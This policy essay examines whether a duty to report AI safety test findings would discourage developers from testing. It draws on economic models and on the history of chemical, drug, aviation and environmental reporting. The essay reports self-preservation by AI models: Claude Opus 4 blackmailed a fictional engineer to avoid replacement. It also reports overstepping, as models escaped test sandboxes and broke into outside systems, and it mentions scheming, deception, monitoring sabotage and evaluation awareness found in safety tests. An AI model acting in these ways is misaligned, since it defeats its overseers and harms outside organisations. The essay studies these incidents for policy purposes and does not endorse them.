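*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) analyses this trade-off with clinical drug trials as its main example. In its model, a company pays for a test that may come out positive, negative or inconclusive. The company can hide a negative result but cannot forge a positive one, and the public cannot tell a hidden result from a test that never took place. Stricter enforcement makes companies hide less but also test less, for two reasons. A company that would have hidden bad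 results now expects a larger fine. A company that would have been honest gains less from testing, because the public becomes less suspicious of silence when a vigilant inspector has found nothing hidden.

Dahm and colleagues conclude that the best policy may tolerate some concealment, and that more monitoring can do harm even when it is free. Part of this result would carry over poorly to AI because it relies on the public watching inspections and adjusting its opinion of the product, whereas California keeps incident reports confidential. The effect of a larger expected fine does not depend on the public watching.

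If test findings became reportable, companies could be tempted to conceal them, judging by current penalties. Even if discovery were certain, a company that considered only California's maximum fine of $1 million would conceal any finding that cost more than that to report. In the EU, a hypothetical company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, so a 10% chance of the maximum fine would be an expected loss of $30 million. However, a scandal could cost far more than the California fine, and concealment works only if every employee who knows about the test stays silent. Sparse records make concealment easier because an investigator has more difficulty showing what the staff knew.

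### What economic theory predicts

Economists have asked since at least the 1980s whether sellers would test their products if they had to reveal the results. In an early paper, *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) concluded that a seller will test its product and disclose the results unless disclosure is mandatory.

The reasoning depends on how buyers interpret a seller's silence. If sellers can test for free and may keep the results to themselves, buyers assume that a silent seller is hiding something. Sellers with good results publish them, then those with middling results publish to avoid being mistaken for the worst, and eventually buyers can infer that any seller still silent has bad results. If disclosure is mandatory, a seller that skips the test can stay silent without seeming to hide anything. Buyers can believe it has no results, because the law would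 have forced it to reveal them.

The result is a theoretical basis for the deterrence argument, but it assumes that testing is free. When tests are expensive, a seller may be silent because it did not want to pay for one, so buyers learn much less from its silence.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, therefore let the cost of testing vary between firms. They write h for the harm a product is expected to cause and π(h) for the firm's profit when buyers know h. Under mandatory disclosure, a test is worth E(π(h)) − π(E(h)) to the firm, which is its average profit when buyers learn h minus its profit when they know only the average of h.

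Another invented example shows how a right to stay silent affects testing. A firm's product is equally likely to be fairly safe or fairly dangerous. The firm earns $10 million if buyers know the product is safe, $2 million if they know it is dangerous and $5 million if they know only the average. Under mandatory disclosure, the firm expects to earn $6 million if it tests, which is $1 million more than if it doesn't. Under voluntary disclosure, it can withhold a bad result. Buyers are somewhat suspicious of silence, so say that a silent firm earns $4 million, whether or not it has tested. The firm then expects to earn $7 million if it tests, which is $3 million more than if it doesn't. If the test costs $2 million, the firm runs it only when disclosure is voluntary.

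Polinsky and Shavell prove that, in their model, a test is always worth more to the firm under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure. A voluntary rule therefore leads to more tests and gives buyers more favorable results, but a mandatory rule also gives them the unfavorable ones. Either rule can be better for society, and they could not find a simple condition for telling which.

Their model fits AI developers imperfectly, for two main reasons. First, the people who might be harmed in the model are the people who buy the product, so safety information affects sales. The victims of a catastrophic AI failure might never have been customers, and a confidential report might hardly affect an AI developer's sales. Second, a test in the model only shows the firm and its buyers how dangerous the product is, and the firm cannot use the result to make the product safer. AI developers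 test largely to repair what they find, a motive the model leaves out.

In the model, mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same amount of testing if a firm must compensate every victim whether or not it was careful. Buyers then have no reason to worry about the risk, so the firm gains nothing by hiding it. AI developers would be in that position only if courts held them liable for all the harm they caused and they could afford to pay for it, which is unlikely for the disasters that SB 53 addresses.

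Less testing isn't always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and that mandatory disclosure is socially desirable for sellers. A seller allowed to withhold its results tests partly in the hope of good news that will raise its price, but a higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller without creating any value, so a disclosure duty could cut out wasteful tests.

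Shavell's result depends on what the seller and buyer know at the start. Bar-Gill and Porat (2020), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, note that the case for mandatory disclosure holds when both are equally well informed before the investigation, but that many owners know more than the buyer from the outset. AI developers certainly know more than their buyers. They are also very unlikely to do too much safety testing, because so much of the harm from a serious fault would fall on outsiders. Shavell's result applies more naturally to tests that a company runs to advertise its model.

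### A closer comparison with pollution

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, studied a problem much closer to red teaming, because the companies in their model look for harms that they can then repair. They started from the complaint that companies avoid looking for their own violations because they fear regulators will use the results against them. The Coors Brewing Company, for example, reviewed its Colorado brewery and found that spilled beer was causing illegal emissions. The state used that review to seek more than $1 million in fines, though it would never otherwise have known about the emissions.

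Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a factory's emissions do $10 million of harm. The owner could stop them for $6 million, but only after an investigation shows where they come from. An investigation creates records, so the regulator has a 50% chance of catching the emissions if the owner has investigated and a 20% chance otherwise. If the fine is $20 million, an owner who has investigated expects to pay $10 million for doing nothing, so they spend the $6 million on repairs. An owner who never investigates expects to pay only $4 million, so they are better off not investigating.

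Lowering the fine would not solve this, because owners who investigated might then not repair the harm. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose a higher fine for companies that did not investigate. In the example, a fine of $50 million for those companies would raise their expected payment to $10 million. The owner would then investigate if investigating cost less than $4 million. Regulators often cannot see how hard a company looked, so they could judge its effort by how the violation came to light, whether the company disclosed it and what it did to repair the damage.

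This supports the deterrence argument's account of incentives but weakens its usual conclusion. A duty to report makes the paper trail nearly complete, so the gap between looking and not looking could be even wider than 50% against 20%. But the model's remedy is to make ignorance more expensive, which is compatible with requiring reports. The model assumes that a company either investigates or doesn't, and that an investigation reveals everything, so it leaves out deliberately gentle tests. It also assumes that the regulator can set fines as high as it needs to, which California's $1 million limit could easily prevent.

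### When the argument is weaker

The deterrence argument is much weaker if developers gain a lot from finding faults early. In the calculation above, each extra million dollars in B lets R rise by a million before the developer stops testing. If B were $400 million instead of $40 million, the developer would run the harder test until R reached $375 million and the basic one until R reached $390 million. A company that sells its models to banks and hospitals might well have that much at stake. However, B includes only losses the developer would suffer. If a fault could kill strangers or do more damage than the company could pay for, the public would gain much more from the test than the developer would.

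The calculation also assumed that a developer that misses a fault never has to report it. Suppose instead that half of all missed faults come to light after release and then cost R to report. Finding a fault early then adds only half of R to the developer's expected costs, and the developer keeps the basic test until R reaches $60 million. Broad duties to report faults after release can therefore protect testing before release. The American state laws currently provide little of this protection.

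Compulsory testing is a more direct answer. Polinsky and Shavell say that if a government could perfectly control how much firms tested, it should make them disclose the results, since the duty to disclose could no longer discourage testing. They doubt that regulators know enough to control testing this well. American rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long brake cables last. The EU's adversarial testing requirement has a similar limit. It would stop a developer from dropping the basic test, but the developer could still drop the harder one once R reached $15 million, because a law can't easily specify how inventive red-teamers must be.

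The few hours needed to write a short confidential report would, on their own, deter almost no tests. Most of R comes from what happens afterwards, which a developer cannot know in advance. An official might take no action, or might open an investigation that delays a release by months. Rules on confidentiality and on how authorities may use reports can therefore change the incentive to test without changing what developers must report.

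R also includes only the drawbacks that the duty adds. Kolt and colleagues list damage to reputation among the drawbacks of reporting, but a developer that publishes a finding in its own safety report has already accepted that damage. Anthropic published its finding about the blackmail of the fictional engineer, so a confidential notice to an official about the same test would have done little more damage to its reputation, though it might still have added legal risk.

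## What happened in other industries that required reports of faults?

American chemical and drug companies must report alarming test results to the government even if their products have hurt nobody. Both industries still run tests, so a reporting duty doesn't necessarily stop companies from looking for faults. But more than a hundred chemical companies paid to settle claims over studies they had not sent in, and companies generally did not test new chemicals when the law didn't require it. Aviation and environmental authorities got more reports by promising leniency to people who came forward. That increase is weaker evidence about deterrence, because a company can report more faults without looking harder for them.

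### Chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act is the main American law on industrial chemicals. Since January 1977, its section 8(e) has required anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain new information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. *Toxic Substances* (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016), an essay for the agency's alumni association, explains that the provision addressed a concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers. One example was vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

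Under section 8(e), a company may have to report a test finding even if there has been no harm outside the laboratory. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) gives the example of a significant increase in tumours in an animal study. The more serious the effect, the less evidence of human exposure the agency requires, and for cancer and birth defects it presumes exposure. The duty also covers chemicals still in research and development, and a company may not dismiss a serious result because it believes nobody is exposed to the substance. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to report that an unreleased model had sabotaged its monitoring in a sealed test, even without evidence that it would do so in real use.

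Many companies did not comply as EPA thought they should. In enforcement cases, the agency found that some companies had seen serious health effects in a study, weighed them against other evidence and wrongly decided that they didn't matter much. This resembles the testers in the mock accounting office leaving out a result because the scenario was far-fetched. EPA thought a company should consider certain serious effects for immediate reporting and assess them more fully later.

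Some companies replied with a version of the deterrence argument. They alleged that EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, and that its very high penalties discouraged them from reviewing their old studies and reporting what they found. EPA denied changing its interpretation, but it wanted the missing studies, so in February 1991 it offered companies a deal called the Compliance Audit Program.

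A company that joined the programme agreed to search its files for reportable studies and send them in by the end of October. It would pay $15,000 for each study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million. In return, EPA waived all other civil penalties for reporting those studies late. Any reportable study the company left out stayed subject to the ordinary penalties, and EPA warned companies outside the programme that it would actively pursue violations.

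The cap made a thorough search cheaper. A company reached the cap with 67 human studies or 167 others, and owed nothing more for further studies. A company with 500 reportable animal studies would have owed $1 million, or $2,000 a study, instead of $3 million. Companies could also work out their maximum penalty before deciding whether to join.

Under the first version of the agreement, companies had to accept that every study they submitted was a violation of the law. In April 1991, EPA changed the terms so that a company neither admitted nor denied a violation but still paid. An admission could have helped anyone suing the company, so the change probably removed another reason not to sign.

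By 1996 EPA had settled with 123 companies, according to its *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, a statement prepared to renew its authority to collect the reports. EPA received 25,222 initial notices between January 1977 and mid-December 2025, but that total includes ordinary reports as well as the programme's submissions, so it doesn't show how many studies companies had withheld. The settlements are still strong evidence that, under a legal duty alone, companies had left many results unreported for years.

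A smaller case followed the same pattern. After EPA filed a complaint against the computer maker Hewlett-Packard in 1998, the company agreed to audit its other facilities in exchange for a $600,000 cap on any resulting penalties. The audit produced nine reports of substantial risk. Without the cap, each would have been a million-dollar enforcement action, according to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*. EPA was listing its own achievements and had reason to make the reports look important, but the company did pay the full $600,000.

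Staying silent could cost much more. In 2005 the chemical company DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in penalties and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, according to a memorandum from EPA's head of enforcement, *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure* (Nakayama, 2005). The penalty alone was ten times the 1991 cap, but it also covered an alleged failure to hand over data under a separate waste law, so only part of it was for breaking section 8(e).

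### Did chemical companies test less?

The 1991 programme dealt with studies that companies had already completed. It shows that high penalties can deter companies from reporting old results and that capping the penalties can prompt them to report, but it can't show how many studies companies never ran.

Section 8(e) requires companies to report bad results, but the act did not require them to test a new chemical before submitting it for EPA's review. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found in 1994 and again in 2005 that companies generally did not do this testing voluntarily. By 1994 EPA had reviewed about 24,000 submissions for new chemicals, and it usually had to predict how toxic a substance was by comparing it with similar molecules.

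This is what the deterrence argument predicts, but chemical companies had many other reasons not to test. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) lists several, drawing partly on work by the legal scholar Mary Lyndon. Long-term safety tests are expensive and rarely prove that a product is safe. Customers cannot easily check or compare safety claims, so they seldom reward a company for good results. News that a substance causes cancer in laboratory animals does lasting harm to its reputation, even if scientists are very unsure about the effect on people. People who sue usually have to prove that a product caused their illness, and a company's own research can supply the proof.

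All these reasons would remain if Congress repealed section 8(e). Isolating the effect of the reporting duty would require comparing testing before and after 1977, or comparing similar companies with and without the duty. GAO's findings include neither comparison. They are consistent with deterrence, but they would look much the same if the duty had no effect on testing.

Some evidence suggests that a duty to report doesn't stop companies from testing. EPA expects about 552 reports a year from about 35 companies, or roughly 16 each, and most of what companies report comes from toxicity testing. These companies are still testing under a duty that is nearly 50 years old. According to EPA, many companies also said that a reported result had led them to act, for example by starting further toxicity studies, warning workers, changing a label or stopping production. This is only modest evidence,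 because the companies had an interest in looking responsible and EPA was making a case for keeping the duty.

Companies also provided data when regulators could otherwise require it. Auer and colleagues describe a voluntary programme in which EPA challenged manufacturers to provide basic test data on chemicals made in quantities of a million pounds or more a year. If nobody volunteered for a chemical, EPA could issue a rule requiring testing. The duty to report bad results did not stop companies from providing data, though it is hard to tell how much of the data came from new tests.

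EPA's estimates work out at about 50 hours and $5,000 for each submission, so a company that fears reporting probably fears what comes afterwards.

### What the chemical reports were worth

The best example in favour of making test results reportable is PFOS, a chemical manufacturers used in stain repellents. Auer and colleagues recount that it came to EPA's attention in the late 1990s through substantial-risk notices, after new studies found unusual and serious effects in animals and detected the chemical in people and wildlife around the world. After discussions with EPA, the American manufacturer phased it out voluntarily, and the agency then strictly limited the use of about 270 related chemicals. Auer and colleagues wrote for an association of former EPA staff and tend to view the agency favourably. PFOS had also already spread worldwide by the time the notices arrived, so they were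 early only compared with waiting for proof of harm to people.

A warning is also useful only if somebody reads it. In October 2025, EPA (2025) announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 risk notifications and sent over 900 of them to other parts of the agency. That backlog equals about five years of reports at the rate EPA now expects. The backlog is hard to reconcile with what EPA said when it argued for renewing the reporting duty, which was that it reviews all submissions shortly after they arrive.

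Companies still disagree with EPA about what they must send. 3M complained that many parts of the guidance are ambiguous and leave companies unsure which studies to submit, according to EPA's *Response to Comment for TSCA Section 8(e) Information Collection Request (ICR) Renewal*. 3M has an interest in narrower rules, but EPA acknowledges that it has not updated key guidance in more than 20 years. Companies and officials still argue over animal studies after half a century, so they would probably argue at least as much over a phrase like "designed to elicit this behavior".

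### Drugs and medical devices

Drug companies have a similar duty during clinical trials. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 312.32, requires the company responsible for a trial to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an expedited report of any animal or laboratory finding that suggests a significant risk to people taking the drug, such as evidence that it causes cancer or birth defects. The duty applies even if someone else ran the test.

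Wagner cites an estimate that testing a single drug cost $231 million in the early 1990s. Drug companies accept that expense, and the risk of having to report bad news, because they cannot sell a new drug in the United States without evidence that it is safe and effective. Their example is therefore weak evidence about tests that a company is free to skip.

Compulsory testing did not remove the temptation to withhold results. Wagner cites a study that found that 20% of new drugs had serious or life-threatening effects that were unknown or undisclosed at approval and emerged within their first 25 years of use. That figure includes both effects that companies missed and effects they hid. The diet treatment fen-phen is a clearer case. Its approved label was based on four cases of a dangerous form of high blood pressure in the lungs, although the company's safety officer knew of 37 more.

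Some makers of medical devices reported test findings selectively or kept thin records of them. Dow Corning, which made silicone breast implants, tested implants in four dogs. The implants seemed to work properly after six months, but after two years the dogs had inflammation that indicated an immune reaction. The company held back the study for several years and then published it without the bad findings. A. H. Robins, which made the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device, had a scientist examine 303 used strings from the device. He found defects in all but 35. Company officials later swore that Robins had no written records of the examinations or the results.

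Wagner presents these cases mainly as responses to the threat of lawsuits, so they cannot show what a reporting duty would do by itself. They also include only cases that came to light, often because patients sued, and nobody can count those that stayed hidden. Still, they show that some companies have kept poor records and published only the reassuring part of a test, as the deterrence argument predicts.

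Regulators can also receive far more reports than they can use. Jarow and colleagues, a team at the FDA, examined a sample of expedited safety reports from cancer-drug trials in 2016 and judged most of them uninformative. A cautious company will tend to report everything if it can be penalized for failing to report but usually not for reporting unnecessarily. Important results then become harder to notice, and a large number of reports does not prove that companies are searching well for faults.

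### Aviation

Aviation authorities encouraged reports by protecting the people who made them. NASA has run the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since the 1970s. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report near misses and their own mistakes to it, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the information. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally does not use the reports to punish anyone. It can also waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

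A 2001 law in Denmark required aviation staff to report near misses and similar events, and promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment in most cases. Reports rose steeply after the law took effect. Danish flying is unlikely to have become so much more dangerous at the same time, so the most plausible explanation is that staff began reporting events they had previously kept quiet about.

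This is good evidence that fear of punishment suppresses reports. It shows little about whether that fear also deters people from looking for faults, because the events happened during ordinary flights. A pilot who comes too close to another aircraft already knows about it and only has to decide whether to report it. AI developers face the same choice when a model misbehaves unexpectedly during ordinary work, but not when they are deciding whether to build a harsher test.

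### Environmental audits

Environmental audits are more like red teaming, because a company has to choose to look for its own violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico used the Coors brewery case to explain why companies avoid looking. Wagner reports that Colorado fined Coors $1.05 million after the company disclosed 189 violations, but settled for $237,000 and lower emissions, or about $1,250 per violation. Wagner thinks bad publicity may have persuaded the state to back down. The Colorado legislature also passed a law protecting companies that audit themselves.

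Other states passed similar laws, which usually offer confidentiality for audit documents, immunity, or both. Immunity removes or reduces penalties for violations that a company finds, discloses and corrects. EPA preferred to reduce penalties without making the documents secret, and adopted this approach in its 1995 Audit Policy. The policy rewards companies for searching for violations as well as disclosing them, because it reduces penalties more for violations found through a systematic audit than for those found by chance. It generally gives no reduction for violations found through monitoring that the law already requires.

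By April 1996, 53 companies had disclosed violations under EPA's final audit policy or an earlier interim version, according to the agency's *Audit Policy Update* (1996). EPA had settled 13 of these cases and waived penalties in most of them. The newsletter has no figure for how many of the companies would have audited themselves without the policy.

Larger numbers can be even harder to interpret. After the Hewlett-Packard case, the EPA made it easier to punish companies for failing to notify it of chemical exports. The chemical industry's trade association then asked for a joint effort with the agency, and companies disclosed more than 10,000 violations. They appear to have come forward because enforcement had become more likely and because they had an organised way to do so. But the violations were missing export notices, and finding one takes much less effort than discovering that a product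 is dangerous.

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed violations later complied better with environmental rules and improved their environmental performance, while regulators shifted their attention elsewhere. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, found that facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected later. Regulators therefore seem to have been lenient with companies that were making a real effort.

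Neither result measures how hard the companies searched. Better compliance could mean that they audited more carefully, or that companies already improving were the most willing to disclose. The link Guerrero and Innes found between audit privileges and lower pollution has the same limitation, because it depends on audits that outsiders mostly cannot see.

Some environmental rules avoid the problem by giving companies little choice about whether to monitor their pollution. Wagner describes rules that require large power plants to install instruments that sample their emissions at regular intervals. If an instrument fails, the regulator assumes that the plant was emitting at the maximum level, so the company gains nothing from missing data. This is close to Pfaff and Sanchirico's idea of making ignorance more expensive. Other rules leave companies much more discretion, such as whether to test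 if their waste is hazardous.

Letting companies choose how to label their work gives them a similar way to avoid regulation. At power-industry conferences, managers of large plants were advised to call component replacements "routine maintenance" when they spoke to EPA, because "modifications" could bring the plants under stricter rules. The companies could follow that advice without hiding the work itself.

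### What carries over to AI

The chemical rules show that a government can require reports of test findings even when the tests cause the harm. Toxicologists deliberately cause tumours by giving animals large doses of a substance, and EPA wants those tumours reported even before anyone has shown that people are at risk. An AI developer therefore cannot dismiss a finding just because its testers provoked it. But scientists have had decades to agree on how to run animal studies and what the results mean for people. There is much less agreement about how to infer a model's behaviour in a real accounting office from a lie it told in a mock one, so a duty modelled on section 8(e) would produce more disputes about which findings matter.

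The lack of standard methods also makes AI testing easier to weaken. A chemical company that skips a cancer study has no results to show, and experts can often spot a badly designed study. But an AI developer can make the scenario in a sabotage test slightly less likely to elicit sabotage and still list the test under the same name. The chemical industry's record may therefore understate how much a reporting duty would reduce the quality of AI tests, even if the number of tests stayed the same.

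However, AI developers have a stronger reason to look for faults than chemical companies do. A chemical company that discovers its product causes cancer can restrict or replace it, but can't stop the substance from causing cancer. An AI developer that finds a fault can retrain the model or add safeguards and then release it. Because early discovery is often worth more to AI developers, the near-absence of voluntary testing by chemical companies is a pessimistic guide to how much AI developers would test.

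The drug industry's experience applies less well to AI. Drug companies must test their products to get a regulator's approval, but American AI developers don't need approval to release a model, so they lack that reason to test. The EU requires adversarial testing but largely lets developers decide how rigorously to test a model.

Because there are only a few leading AI developers, an authority could examine each one's tests in detail and ask why a test had disappeared or become less demanding. EPA, by contrast, had roughly 400 full-time inspectors for the whole country in 2000, according to Wagner, and could not check every plant. But removing names, which works for thousands of pilots, would protect an AI company much less, because anyone who follows the field might recognise the model from a description of the test. If the number of reports fell, researchers also could not easily tell whether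 models had become safer or developers were looking less hard, because there would be only a few companies, each using different tests.

Immunity would also do less for AI developers than it did for pilots and polluters, who had usually broken a rule and wanted to avoid the penalty. A developer normally breaks no rule when a test produces a contained finding, so there is usually no fine to waive. Immunity would help developers little if they mainly fear a delayed release, an investigation or a lawsuit. The 1991 chemical programme is a better precedent in this respect, because companies knew before they opened their files the most they would have to pay.

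## Have AI developers tested or disclosed less when findings cost them?

No AI developer is known to have tested less because it would have had to report what it found. This is weak evidence against the deterrence argument, because no law has yet required developers to report contained test findings as incidents. The closest available evidence is how developers respond to publicity. Anthropic attracted a lot of publicity when its model blackmailed a fictional engineer in a test, and it went on publishing similar findings. But one company's behaviour can't show what others decided not to test, and developers may respond differently to bad press than to an investigation.

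### The blackmail finding

Anthropic found the blackmail during its first broad alignment assessment, a set of tests for hidden goals, deception, sabotage and similar problems. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail more often when the fictional company's emails suggested that the replacement system did not share its values. But it still did so in 84% of runs when the emails described a more capable replacement with the same values. Earlier Claude models did it less often, though still in a noticeable share of runs.

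Anthropic published other findings in the same system card that a cautious company might have left out. Apollo Research had tested an early version of the model and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic blamed this largely on the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, and admitted that it had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training. Overall, it concluded that the extreme behaviour was hard to elicit outside scenarios built to produce it and did not seem to reflect a tendency in ordinary use.

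The press was more interested in the blackmail. Axios put it in a headline the day after the release, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), and the blogger Willison was not surprised that the story drew so much media attention.

After the coverage, Anthropic published further details and ran similar tests on 16 models, emphasising that the problem was not unique to Claude. This is the opposite of what the deterrence argument predicts. Doing so was also in Anthropic's interest, since the company looked less bad once its competitors' models had done the same thing.

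### Later system cards

Anthropic kept reporting on misalignment. Its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.5 covered sabotage, sycophancy and whether the model noticed it was being tested. In February 2026, Anthropic included another alignment assessment in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. In a separate report, it rated the risk of sabotage by that model "very low but not negligible".

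In 2025, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4's tendency to misbehave as comparable to that of earlier models. Some of its later judgments were less favorable. According to *Section 4a*, hugobowne's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called that model its best-aligned release so far but also probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk, because a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as rating that model's alignment risk very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model posed more alignment risk than previous Sonnet models. A month later, it found no new concerning alignment properties in Claude Opus 5.

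So Anthropic kept covering the subject after 2025, but it is hard to say whether it reported more findings or fewer. The company had warned that the form of these assessments would change substantially as it learned more, and the models changed too. It could also cover more kinds of misbehaviour while testing each one more gently. Outside opinion on the tests' quality is mixed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, credited Anthropic in July 2026 with strong elicitation in its tests for scheming. But thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought the company's process for judging the most serious risks was breaking down. Neither linked the quality of the tests to publicity.

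Anthropic is also a poor test of the deterrence argument. It gets the Institute's best grades for sharing information, so it may be the developer that publicity is least likely to deter. A more cautious competitor could have read the coverage in May 2025 and decided never to build a blackmail scenario, and nobody outside the company would know.

### Disclosure across companies

Two indices compare how much AI companies disclose. One of them, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and the French company Mistral 37. Companies seem to have become more secretive in the year of the blackmail story, but this shouldn't be read as deterrence, for several reasons.

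The team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Alibaba, so the two averages do not measure quite the same thing. Every company scored in 2024 submitted a report, but six of those scored in 2025 did not, including Anthropic and Mistral, so the team looked for their information itself. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so part of Anthropic's small decline may be only because it did not submit one.

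More importantly, most of the indicators have little to do with test findings. Many concern training data, computing power and customers. Five concern risks, including whether the company tests for them before release and whether it publishes enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. None of them measures how demanding the tests were, so a developer could remove the email about replacement from the mock accounting office and still get full marks for testing. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish risk evaluations but say little about their methods, which would reveal whether a test had been made gentler.

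According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the index team concluded that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives or disincentives. IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14, a gap that is hard to explain by a deterrent unless it affects some companies more than others. IBM sells mainly to businesses, and companies that do so tend to score well, perhaps because their customers ask for documentation.

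Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more relevant to this question. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public evidence and survey answers collected up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. One of the 37 indicators covers reporting serious incidents to governments, other companies or the public, and it treats near misses, scheming by models and dangerous capabilities as worth reporting. It has no score of its own and only contributes to the grade for information sharing.

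| Company | Information-sharing grade | What the Institute found on notifying governments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | A written procedure for identifying and reporting incidents under California and EU law |
| OpenAI | B− | No written requirement to notify any outside body |
| Google DeepMind | B− | Aims to share information if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |
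| Meta | D+ | Will give authorities summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, "as appropriate" |
| xAI | D | Nothing found |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | D | Chinese rules require reports of unlawful content |
| DeepSeek | D− | Same Chinese rules |
| Mistral | D− | Nothing found |

OpenAI's answer describes its own policy, but SB 53 requires it to report critical safety incidents regardless. In the index's previous edition, the Future of Life Institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five American developers it covered. Anthropic wrote its procedure to comply with SB 53 and the EU AI Act, so those laws probably prompted it. This effect is on paperwork, though, and the index can't show whether any developer tested less. The Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell a secretive company from a careless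 one.

### Do open companies draw more scrutiny?

Arnold and Llerena claim that openness attracts scrutiny, which is probably true for individual events. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures by July 2026. KQED could describe in detail what their models had done, but it could only warn that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI didn't mean nothing had happened.

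Anthropic might have avoided some of this attention by keeping quiet when Claude models got into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic says that neither of the two it managed to contact had noticed the activity. It published the incidents anyway, though secrecy would have been risky because the outside testing company Irregular also knew about them and OpenAI's disclosure had just made such break-ins a news story.

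Companies can also draw criticism for withholding or delaying safety reports. Fortune contrasted the full safety report for Claude Opus 4 with recent models from Google and OpenAI, whose reports had been late or missing. In the Institute's index, the most open company has the best overall grade, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral have failing grades. Openness therefore seems to help a company's general reputation even if a particular finding hurts it. But critics of the deterrence argument still have to account for the fact that a manager decides about one test at a time, and the press rarely reports a missing test.

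### Why Anthropic stopped some tests in 2026

Anthropic cut back its testing in the summer of 2026 after a damaging discovery, the three break-ins it disclosed on 30 July. It paused outside testers' cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models for "several weeks", according to Reuters, and briefly paused its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it also suspended some of its riskier training. Both kinds of evaluation had resumed by 31 August.

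The pause was a response to unsafe tests. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that an outside tester's environment had internet access by mistake. Anthropic used the pause to add software that blocks escape attempts as they happen and to isolate its high-risk tests more strongly. It also asked outside testers to verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed.

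A reporting duty is a poor explanation for these events. A break-in alone is usually not reportable in California, and Anthropic had already made the three incidents public, so stopping the tests could not have kept them secret. The legal position also did not change between July and late August, when testing resumed.

Anthropic then made some of its tests more likely to reveal problems. In a later assessment, it admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that the model can solve only by breaking the rules. A developer trying to avoid findings would be unlikely to add such tests.

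Still, the new precautions may make other tests less adversarial. Testers must now tell the model explicitly what it may not touch, and stop the run if it oversteps. These rules are sensible, but they give testers fewer chances to see what a model does without a warning. If cybersecurity tests produce fewer findings after August 2026, the precautions could be the reason, whether or not there is a reporting duty.

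### Why no clean test exists

In January 2026, SB 53 created the first American duty to report AI safety incidents, but it excluded almost all contained findings, including deception in evaluations designed to elicit it. Comparing developers' behaviour before and after that date therefore can't show how they would respond to a duty to report such findings. New York's law uses the same definition, so it won't provide this evidence either.

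SB 53 also required large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, which could increase disclosure even if incident reporting reduced it. Models became more capable during the same months, and the Hugging Face breach gave every developer a new reason to improve its tests. Counting published findings would not separate the effect of incident reporting from the effects of these other changes.

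### A study that could settle the matter

A useful study would need a law that made some contained findings reportable but not others, and researchers with access to the developers' tests from at least a year before the law was announced. California could pass such a law if the Legislature acts on the state agencies' recommendations due in November, but researchers may then have little time to collect the earlier data.

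The most important thing to measure would be how strong the tests are. Researchers could keep a copy of an existing model and run each developer's old and new tests on it. Because the copy never changes, if the new tests found less misbehaviour, the difference would have to come from the tests.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's sabotage tests produce misbehaviour in 30% of runs before the law and 18% afterwards. Its privacy tests, whose findings are not reportable, go from 25% to 23%. Something other than the law may have made all the tests slightly gentler, so the researchers subtract the change in the privacy tests:

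(18 − 30) − (23 − 25) = −10.

The estimated effect of the law is a fall of 10 percentage points. If both sets of tests had weakened equally, the estimate would be zero.

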